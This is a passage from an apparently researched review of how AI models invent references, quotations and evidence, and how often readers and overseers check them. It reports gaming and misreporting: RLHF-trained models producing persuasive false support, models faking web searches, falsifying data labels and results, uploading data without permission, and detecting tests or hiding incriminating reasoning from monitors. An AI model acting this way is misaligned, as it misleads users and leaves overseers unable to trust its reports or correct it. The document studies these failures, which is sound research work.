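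Search also helped less with recent papers. Accuracy was 28 points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for popular older ones, so the models were still relying on memory. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60% for AI papers published in 2025 to 35% for those published in 2026, although both groups appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers.

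A web link that fails may not have been invented, because links to real pages can stop working. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems with search, including two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed. The researchers looked for old copies of the failed pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They counted a link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. By that rule, between 3% and 13% of all addresses were invented, depending on the system.

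The researchers call these figures conservative, but the archive never saved some real pages, and the rule counts those as invented. Comparisons between systems are more informative. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once existed. None of the failed links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models, including GPT-4.1, had an archived copy. This suggests those models sometimes composed addresses instead of copying them from search results.

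More searching did not reliably reduce the share of invented web addresses. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Google's agent accounts for the gap, since it invented 13.3% and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. An agent's design therefore seems to matter more than the number of searches it runs.

Xu and colleagues found no general benefit from search. When they turned on search and step-by-step reasoning, the average rate of invention went from 53% to 55%, and GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. This is weak evidence against search, because they turned on both features together and used an outside service that did not give them each developer's full search system.

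A working link may lead to a source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research reports with citations. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant content, but factual accuracy was between 39% and 77%. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, though the links looked as good as before. OpenBioRQ also found that cited papers usually exist but often support a statement only partly. Together, these results suggest that search reduces invented sources more than it reduces unsupported citations.

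### Invented quotations

To quote accurately, a model must reproduce every word, which is easiest when it has been given the document. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and asked them 222 questions. The models had to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program then searched for each quotation in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and marked omissions.

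All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A failed quotation could be entirely invented or just slightly altered, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often models invent quotations.

Zhang and colleagues also had an AI judge decide whether the quotations alone supported every detail of a claim. When they did not, the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations.

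| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotations given | Claims fully supported after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The stronger models almost never invent quotations in this setting. Their usual fault is to quote too little. Most of Claude Opus 5's claims had support somewhere in the guidelines, but a reader could not confirm them from the quotations alone.

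Models can also wrongly confirm that a source supports a claim or contains a quotation. *Is this Citation on Point?* asked models to check legal citations, including some that it had altered to point to the wrong page. In about two thirds of the bad citations that the models accepted, they claimed that the page "expressly states" or otherwise directly supports the point. In 92% of the hard cases with a quotation that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. A simple text search would expose this error, though the figure does not measure how often GPT-5 invents quotations.

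Misquotation is more common when an assistant has to find the source itself. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot.

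Those problems include misattributed, altered and invented quotations. Perplexity quoted a British union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity had put a close paraphrase inside quotation marks. In the same answer, it quoted a spokesperson for Birmingham City Council, but the journalists could not find those words anywhere.

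Nieman Lab reports that in the BBC's own first round, on answers from December 2024, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. The later study's figure is similar, but the two are not directly comparable because the first round counted quotations and the later study counted answers. Both studies tested assistants that are now more than a year old.

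Much less research has measured how often models invent quotations when they quote from memory, without a document or search. The invented line from the Intel manual in *Refusing the Impossible* is a single case. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch came across quoted text that was missing from the cited pages but left it for a separate study. The rate of invented quotations is probably high for obscure texts. If GPT-4.1 reproduces even a short bibliographic record almost perfectly only when a paper has more than about 1,200 citations, it is unlikely to recall an exact sentence from a paper that few people have quoted.

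## Whether training on human approval makes invented evidence more convincing

Counts of invented references don't measure how many people believe them. After training, a model could invent fewer sources but make the remaining ones harder to spot. People who see invented evidence as a failure of oversight expect this to happen wherever raters reward answers without checking them. Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question, but other researchers have since found serious faults in it.

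### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that RLHF can raise both the reward model's score and the ratings given by people under time pressure, while true correctness stays about the same. It assumes that the reward model has learned the same weaknesses as human raters.

However, R(human) might not rise, because the model's training scores come only from the reward model, not from the people who will judge it later. Models often raise an automatic score in ways that a person would reject at a glance. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model whose barely readable text scored well on a standard automatic measure. If the hypothesis is right, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept, should rise after training.

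### The reading experiment

Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and QuALITY, a reading test. Each passage is about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They cut each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then used RLHF to train two new versions of it, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about reading questions. The other learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

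Wen and colleagues then hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 as evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, particularly anyone who blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than ordinary raters. For each of 250 questions, an evaluator saw the passage, the two options and a model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and did not know which version of the model had written the answer.

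A parallel experiment on programming used a different model, ten students and ten minutes per program.

| Measure, before and after RLHF | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

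Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the model was trained with the task's own reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions answered wrongly, so they compare two arguments on the same question. The sampling method implies that each rate comes from roughly 100 questions. With samples of that size, chance would typically shift the difference by about 7 points, so a rise of 24 points is unlikely to be luck. About three quarters of the evaluators made more errors after training, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, and after training they accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.

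Wen and colleagues also trained a version with R\* as the reward, so it was rewarded only for choosing correct answers. They tested it on 160 of the questions, and the false positive rate rose much less. Evaluators often said they were unsure because the explanations were unconvincing. This suggests that the choice of reward, more than the additional training, made wrong answers persuasive.

In the programming experiment, the student evaluators could write their own tests and run the program on them, but these predictable checks gave little protection against a model that had trained on similar ones. In a pilot study, students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. In the examples they describe, the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote,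 while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first one.

### What the evaluators believed

Both the starting model and the trained ones tended to invent evidence for their answers. The evaluators' comments suggest that the trained models' inventions fitted the answer, while the starting model's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, an evaluator wrote that some of the starting model's evidence supported the other answer. The trained models also selected real passages more persuasively and contradicted themselves less.

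Wen and colleagues measured how convincing wrong answers were overall, but did not count how often each version invented evidence. Their evidence about fabrication consists of examples, which can't show how much of the 24-point rise came from inventions and how much from better arguments.

In the most detailed example, the models were asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open access journals, which make research free to read. Both the starting model and the trained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave a vague argument with no figures. The trained model presented two quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

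Only some of these statistics are fabricated, though Wen and colleagues present them all that way. The first quotation describes a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan, which estimated that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The model copied this almost word for word from a paragraph in Suber's *Open Access*, which gives the same figures. The second quotation credits Robert Kiley and colleagues with a 2008 estimate that open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year. Suber's chapter contains nothing like it, and mentions Australia only in connection with a later study, with different figures.

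An evaluator who searched the passage for both quotations would have found only the first, because the second was invented. But the real quotation doesn't support the answer either, since a gain to the British economy isn't evidence about publishers' income. Only checking whether each quotation supports the answer would have exposed both problems. Mixing a genuine quotation with an invented one also made a partial check misleading, because anyone who looked up just the Houghton and Sheehan figures would have had more reason to trust the rest.

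### What the critics found in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they ran the original code while trying to extend the experiment, and the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting version of the model supplied with the code answered B to 88.5% of questions.

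The code had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86% to 88% of the examples. In those cases, the model answering the questions could do little except guess and then argue for its guess.

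The open access example fits this account. The real quotation comes from the first page of Suber's chapter, which the cut would have left in place. His discussion of redirecting money comes twelve pages later. The model seems to have quoted the part of the text it had and invented the rest.

The reward models received even less information. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, with none of the story. That input could not show whether a quotation was real, so the reward models could only favour arguments that sounded good.

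Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper mentions neither of these features. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the story isn't among them. But the list also leaves the story out of the trained model's input, even though the code supplied part of it, so readers could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated. The appendix doesn't mention that the stories were cut short.

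The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. They did not repeat the training for this task.

### What changed when they fixed it

They did repeat the reading experiment with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. The reward hacking disappeared, meaning that the reward model's score no longer rose while accuracy fell.

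They also told the model that a program would compare each quotation with the story and label it verified or unverified, and they instructed the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. The repeat therefore tested training in which a judge can check the evidence, where an invented quotation loses much of its value. This fits the oversight argument, which predicts trouble only when judges don't check.

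A further run makes it less clear which fault caused the hacking. Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step, but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. In their summary, they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but this run shows that missing information alone was not enough to cause it. Changing the model or adding the reasoning step must have helped prevent it.

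Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as requiring a fall in accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that people approve more answers while accuracy stays flat. A model at chance accuracy could still have become more persuasive. Testing this would have required human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in any of their runs.

It is therefore unknown whether the improved model's remaining mistakes had become more convincing. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that people accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the repeat. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is:

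before: 0.51 × 46.7% ≈ 24%

after: 0.28 × 70.2% ≈ 20%

The overseer would accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, because the model makes fewer mistakes, but would miss a much larger share of those it does make. The number of wrong answers accepted would rise only if people accepted more than about 85% of the wrong answers they saw. Better accuracy can make up for more persuasive errors, but this is little help to someone who relies on checking to catch a particular serious mistake.

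### The reply, and what survives

Wen, the first author, told Chandna and colleagues that he hid the story from the reward model because human judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help that the reward model lacked.

In a longer response, the original team argue that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also say that hiding the story imitates real supervision, in which people have no time to check every answer against a long document. They call the experiment a model organism, a system that researchers build to study a fault, but maintain that the deception was unintended.

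The point about computing power is weak because a company that shortened its documents this severely would soon notice that its model wasn't learning to answer questions, and would have a commercial reason to fix it. The argument about raters is better, because a person with a few minutes to rate an answer with ten references is in much the same position as a judge without access to the story. But the original paper presented its result as emerging naturally from standard training, which a model organism can't establish.

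When a model usually could not know the answer and was graded by a judge that could not check it, the model learned to produce false support that people with three minutes to judge were more likely to believe. This narrower finding still holds, because the faults in the training code don't undermine the human judgements, though they do limit the kinds of training to which the result applies.

These conditions arise with citations as well as with faulty code. A model without search often can't determine whether a suitable paper exists, and a rater who doesn't look up references can't tell an invented one from a real one. The danger should be greatest for obscure claims and smallest where developers automatically check references during training. In line with this, Naboulsi found that asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models. However, that result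 concerns how often models invent references, not how convincing the references are, and post-training involves much more than human ratings.

The experiment should carry little weight as evidence about ordinary training. It shows that training on human approval can make false evidence more convincing when evaluators don't check it, but no one has measured how often this happens in the training of current commercial models.

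### Whether models ever invent evidence knowingly

Guessing could explain everything in the reading experiment, and Kalai and colleagues also use it to explain most invented facts. A model that knowingly invents evidence would be a more serious problem for overseers, because giving the model more knowledge wouldn't fix it. "Knowingly" here means only that the model has information, in its written reasoning or the record of its actions, that the evidence doesn't exist, and presents the evidence as real anyway. This doesn't require the model to be conscious.

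Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small program that classifies a model's outputs from its internal activity, could detect when their models were misleading people. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage it. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than chance. Either the model had no internal signal that its output was wrong, or the probe measured the wrong signal.

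OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, contains the best-known early account of a model knowingly inventing evidence. o1 was one of the first models to reason at length in writing before answering. When users asked for references that it could not look up, it sometimes made up plausible ones even though its reasoning indicated that they weren't real.

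More recent system cards focus on false claims about actions, such as a search the model never ran. These provide clearer evidence than invented references because a record of the model's actions shows whether it searched, while a model writing a reference from memory may have no information about whether the work exists.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour that the company had found in GPT-5.1 and classed as deceptive. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, an error in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model opened its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI found that this accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour at release.

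This case is better evidence about commercial training than the reading experiment, since it happened in a model the public used. A reward for appearing to consult sources produced false signs of having consulted them, as expected from the oversight argument. But the cause was an error in the training setup, and OpenAI doesn't mention human raters in its explanation. OpenAI also found the behaviour by testing for it.

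Invented results appear in coding work too. In *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol seriously misbehaved in about one in 400 tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work. OpenAI's examples of this misbehaviour included making up research results and uploading sensitive data without permission.

Newer models do better on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false reports, such as claiming to have finished or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needed to search but its search tool was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent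 such deception.

Reports on Anthropic's models show a similar improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes earlier models that frequently invented tool results, as if they had run a command or queried a database. Mythos Preview instead told the user that it lacked the tool. In a test with missing context, it scored 93.8%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, it matched the earlier best of 95.4%. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

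Most of these tests can't distinguish a knowing falsehood from a careless one. A model may write that its tests passed because such reports usually end with that claim. Experiments that vary the consequences of a falsehood are more informative, because errors caused by a lack of knowledge should occur regardless of the consequences.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran an experiment on GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI describes in the system card. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. At the original rate, about 34 of these runs would have contained false labels, but none did. Astra could evidently avoid falsifying labels when the prompt gave it a reason to. In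 some follow-up conversations about earlier false labels, it repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

Safety training also appears to matter. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research measured how often models took covert deceptive actions across 24 simulated environments. The average rate was 5.1% for OpenAI's o3, 2.5% for GPT-5, and 28.4% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, meaning one without the usual safety training. The gap suggests that a developer can suppress much of this behaviour, but the environments covered many kinds of deception, and invented sources may not follow the same pattern.

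The low rates for the newest models are hard to interpret. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and Apollo had so little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. Researchers could describe o1's inventions as knowing only because its written reasoning showed that they were. If a later model's reasoning contains no such evidence, the model may have stopped knowingly inventing sources, or it may have stopped writing down that it does.

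## Whether readers check citations, and what unchecked ones do to their trust

If a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal that it invented a source, an overseer can find out only by looking the source up. Most chatbot users say they check at least some answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. 947 said they checked AI answers some of the time, 39 said never, and 14 said always. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

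Studies that record people's behaviour find much less checking. They also find that citations make answers seem slightly more trustworthy, even though few readers look at the citations. It is less clear whether citations lead people to accept more wrong answers, because the main experiment on that question used only real sources.

### How often people check

The lowest rate of opening cited links comes from everyday browsing. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. When a search page included one of Google's AI summaries, people opened a link in the summary on 1% of visits. The figure is approximate, because Pew reran the searches in April to see which pages had summaries and recorded at most three links from each. The data probably include many casual searches that gave people little reason to check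 anything.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured citation checking in an experiment with 303 people recruited through Prolific. Each person typed in ten of their own questions and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 saw links from a web search on the answer, and 87 saw links picked at random from other participants' questions.

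Each citation was a number in brackets that revealed a web address when a participant hovered over it. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation as checking it. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 participants did it at least once.

The 9.8% figure overstates how often people checked that a page existed, because an address alone doesn't show that it does. Some of the pointing may also have been accidental. Among people who saw five numbers, 58% pointed at at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw a single number. People may have been more curious about longer lists, but stray mouse movements could also explain the difference.

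In one small study, students rarely checked references even when their task was to judge whether an answer was right. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates this task with nine AI systems and did not mention references in the instructions. The rates at which students pointed at or clicked on references were below 25% on every system, and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Students often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, and most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. A sample of 12 is too small to rank the systems, but the low rates on all nine are consistent with the larger studies.

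Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded more checking in a quiz where 308 people could see an AI assistant's answers. They recorded the most in a preliminary study where 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can change how people behave.

| Setting | What counted as a check | Rate |
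|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches with an AI summary | Opening a link in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Rating answers to one's own questions | Pointing at a citation number | 9.8% of answers |
| Students judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |
| Quiz with an AI assistant's answers | Opening at least one source | 25.8% of answers |
| Answering questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud | Opening a source | 63.8% |

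The studies counted different things, so their rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people check more when a question has a definite answer, and much more when they have to explain their thinking aloud to a researcher. In the earlier example with hypothetical approval rates, a model gained by inventing sources as long as raters looked up fewer than a third of them. In these studies, only the people who were thinking aloud checked that often.

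Averages also don't show how much people differ. In the quiz, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. A participant picked at random to judge an answer with an invented source would have about a 61% chance of being someone who never opened a source in the quiz.

### What citations do to trust

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants' average trust rating was 7.73 out of 10 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. The small difference between one and five could easily be chance, so participants seem to have treated five sources much like one. This suggests that adding more fabricated citations to an answer that already has one wouldn't make casual readers trust it much more.

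Random citations also appeared to raise trust, though by less than relevant ones. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points to a rating and that random ones added 0.27 points less, a net gain of about 0.13. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so the gain from random citations could be chance.

The 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. Random and relevant citations looked identical until someone pointed at them, which people did for about one answer in ten. To lower the average by 0.27 points, those checks would have had to reduce each affected rating by almost 3 points. But when people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, less than a point below the usual rating for an answer with citations.

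Ding and colleagues treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. The lower trust in answers with random citations may therefore reflect chance differences between the 87 people who got them and the 110 who got relevant ones. If so, unchecked random citations may have raised trust about as much as relevant ones did.

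Checking appeared to remove the benefit. Answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance. Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, because people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to look at its sources. Participants who found an irrelevant source didn't become noticeably more wary, since their ratings of later answers did not fall.

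A much larger experiment gives a more reliable estimate. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults the answers Google's AI had given to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Li and Aral preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

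One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Links raised the score by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend.

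To test the effect of bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in seven of the nine answers. Five of the replacements were broken links, and two led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group with links saw some answers with a bad link and some without, so they could compare the same person's ratings of both kinds.

A bad link lowered the trust score by 0.021 points, with a standard error of 0.014. The true effect probably lies between a loss of 0.05 points and a gain of 0.01. Even a loss of 0.05 points would be about half of what the links had added.

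Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because each altered answer had only one bad link among working ones. An answer with only false references might lose more trust, at least among people who tried several links.

The evidence on irrelevant pages is also much weaker than the evidence on broken links. Irrelevant links lowered trust by 0.009 points, but the standard error was 0.066 because only two answers had them. The experiment could have missed a loss larger than the benefit of having links.

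Participants had little chance of noticing a bad link. People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers. Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating questions, so some of those extra clicks may not have been on links. People shown links paid most attention to the first answer they saw, but a bad link there had no detectable effect on trust either.

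Google's answer on how governments fight inflation mistakenly included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, or falling prices. It cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because its original reference was already wrong. In the main comparison, people still trusted the answer significantly more when it came with its links.

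In both experiments, people who saw citations saw them on every answer, so unchecked citations couldn't help them tell true answers from false ones. A reader might still reasonably expect a system that shows its sources to be more reliable overall. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said links gave the impression that the chatbots "actually went in and did research". An invented reference gives the same impression without any research behind it.

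Warren and colleagues also tested whether such impressions last. They showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with source icons or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. These additions slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, readers often never learn whether an answer was correct, so their first impression may last.

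### Why real sources helped people reject wrong answers

An overseer can trust an answer more without making a worse decision. Trust is how far people say they believe an answer, reliance is whether they adopt it, and accuracy is whether their final judgement is right. Ding and colleagues measured trust, as did Li and Aral. Kim and colleagues measured reliance and accuracy in a quiz, and sources improved both.

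The quiz used difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot test, fewer than half of the participants had answered each question correctly. For every question, people saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

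The results for Theta's wrong answers were:

| Measure | No sources or explanation | Sources only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's confidence in their final answer (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |
| Rating of how well Theta justified its answer (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 5.51 | 5.44 |
| Agreed with Theta | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Gave the correct answer | 21.8% | 31.8% | 17.2% | 23.1% |

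Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. For Theta's correct answers, sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4% without an explanation, and from 78.2% to 79.9% with one.

These results are compatible with the experiments on trust. People were more confident in their final answers when Theta gave sources, even when Theta was wrong. They also thought a wrong answer with sources was better justified than one with nothing to support it. However, the sources did help some people notice that Theta was wrong.

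They could do this because the sources were good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that they were all real and relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta gave a wrong answer, its sources could reveal the error. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources conflicted with it. A broken link or a random web page can raise doubts, but it seldom gives the reader the right answer.

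When Theta was wrong, people who opened sources answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without sources. Careful people may be more likely both to open a link and to get the answer right, so the sources may explain only part of the gap. People who opened sources still gave the wrong answer almost two thirds of the time, even though the pages were accurate.

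The task also encouraged scepticism more than the trust experiments did. Participants had to choose between two answers, and half of Theta's answers were false. People in the experiment by Ding and colleagues asked whatever they liked and only had to rate the reply. ChatGPT was probably right about most of their questions, so there were fewer mistakes to find by checking a good source.

If the quiz had used invented sources, the few people who opened them would have found nothing, which might have made them suspicious. Most would have seen three plausible links and probably felt more confident. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their experiment shows that real sources can protect readers, but it can't show how often invented ones lead people to accept a wrong answer.

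### How far ordinary readers stand in for paid overseers

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by judging answers badly, because their pay didn't depend on it. Ding and colleagues paid $2, Li and Aral paid $2.40 and Kim and colleagues paid $3.75. An editor or a judge who relies on an invented source may be publicly embarrassed, and so has more reason to look it up. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of people said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people were sceptical of medical answers whatever sources or confidence labels the chatbot displayed.

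Higher stakes don't guarantee better judgement, however. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators double for correct decisions, but with three minutes per answer, they still accepted most of the RLHF-trained models' wrong answers about the stories. Online participants who rate chatbot answers for a small fee are a fairly good stand-in for raters under that kind of time pressure, but not for an editor who has a week and a professional reputation to protect.

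Expertise seems to make readers check citations more, but selectively. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people who had or were studying for a PhD use AI search engines and Google. For each AI answer, the participants pointed at about two sources and opened about one. With Google, they pointed at about 12 results and opened about four. Part of the difference is because the AI systems showed only four or five sources per answer. The participants were also thinking aloud, and the researchers encouraged them to click on links, so they probably checked more than they would have alone.

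Readers' own opinions strongly affected how much they checked. When a question was phrased to support a view they already held, such as why zoos should exist, they opened an average of 0.48 sources. When it went against their view, they opened 1.72. One of the experts said, "I'll just see that there is a source." Overseers may behave the same way. If so, they are most likely to miss an invented source when it supports something they already believe.

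Two studies of tools for professional work also found that users can be too trusting. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried an AI system for writing systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question. Twenty-two of them reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking. The proportion was 30% among researchers and 43.5% among other users, but the sample was too small to show whether researchers were more cautious. The study asked about attitudes and did not observe whether people checked.

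*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a task closer to an overseer's job. Participants judged whether an AI tool had correctly extracted information from documents, a common task in biomedical research and law. They received either the full source text, selected passages from it or the model's own explanation. The explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. Similarly, in the quiz, explanations without sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

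Together, these studies suggest that the 9.8% rate shouldn't be applied directly to professionals, who may check much more when their role requires it. But experts also take sources on trust, and an institution can't assume its staff will check citations without being told to. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) described little formal guidance on checking them.

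Some overseers are AI models that score other models' answers, and the evidence on whether citations sway them is mixed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a test of whether invented book references bias AI judges, and *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that these judges can favour an answer merely because a label attributes it to an expert. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), however, an AI judge often called added references unnecessary and lowered the score.

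## How many invented references get past moderators, editors and peer reviewers

Moderators, editors and peer reviewers have more reason than ordinary readers to check references, because judging a manuscript is their job. The references to nonexistent works that they miss end up in the published literature, where several teams have searched for them. The teams agree that the number rose sharply from about 2024 but disagree about the level. The two largest audits produced estimates for the same archive that differ about twentyfold.

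### Counting inventions across whole archives

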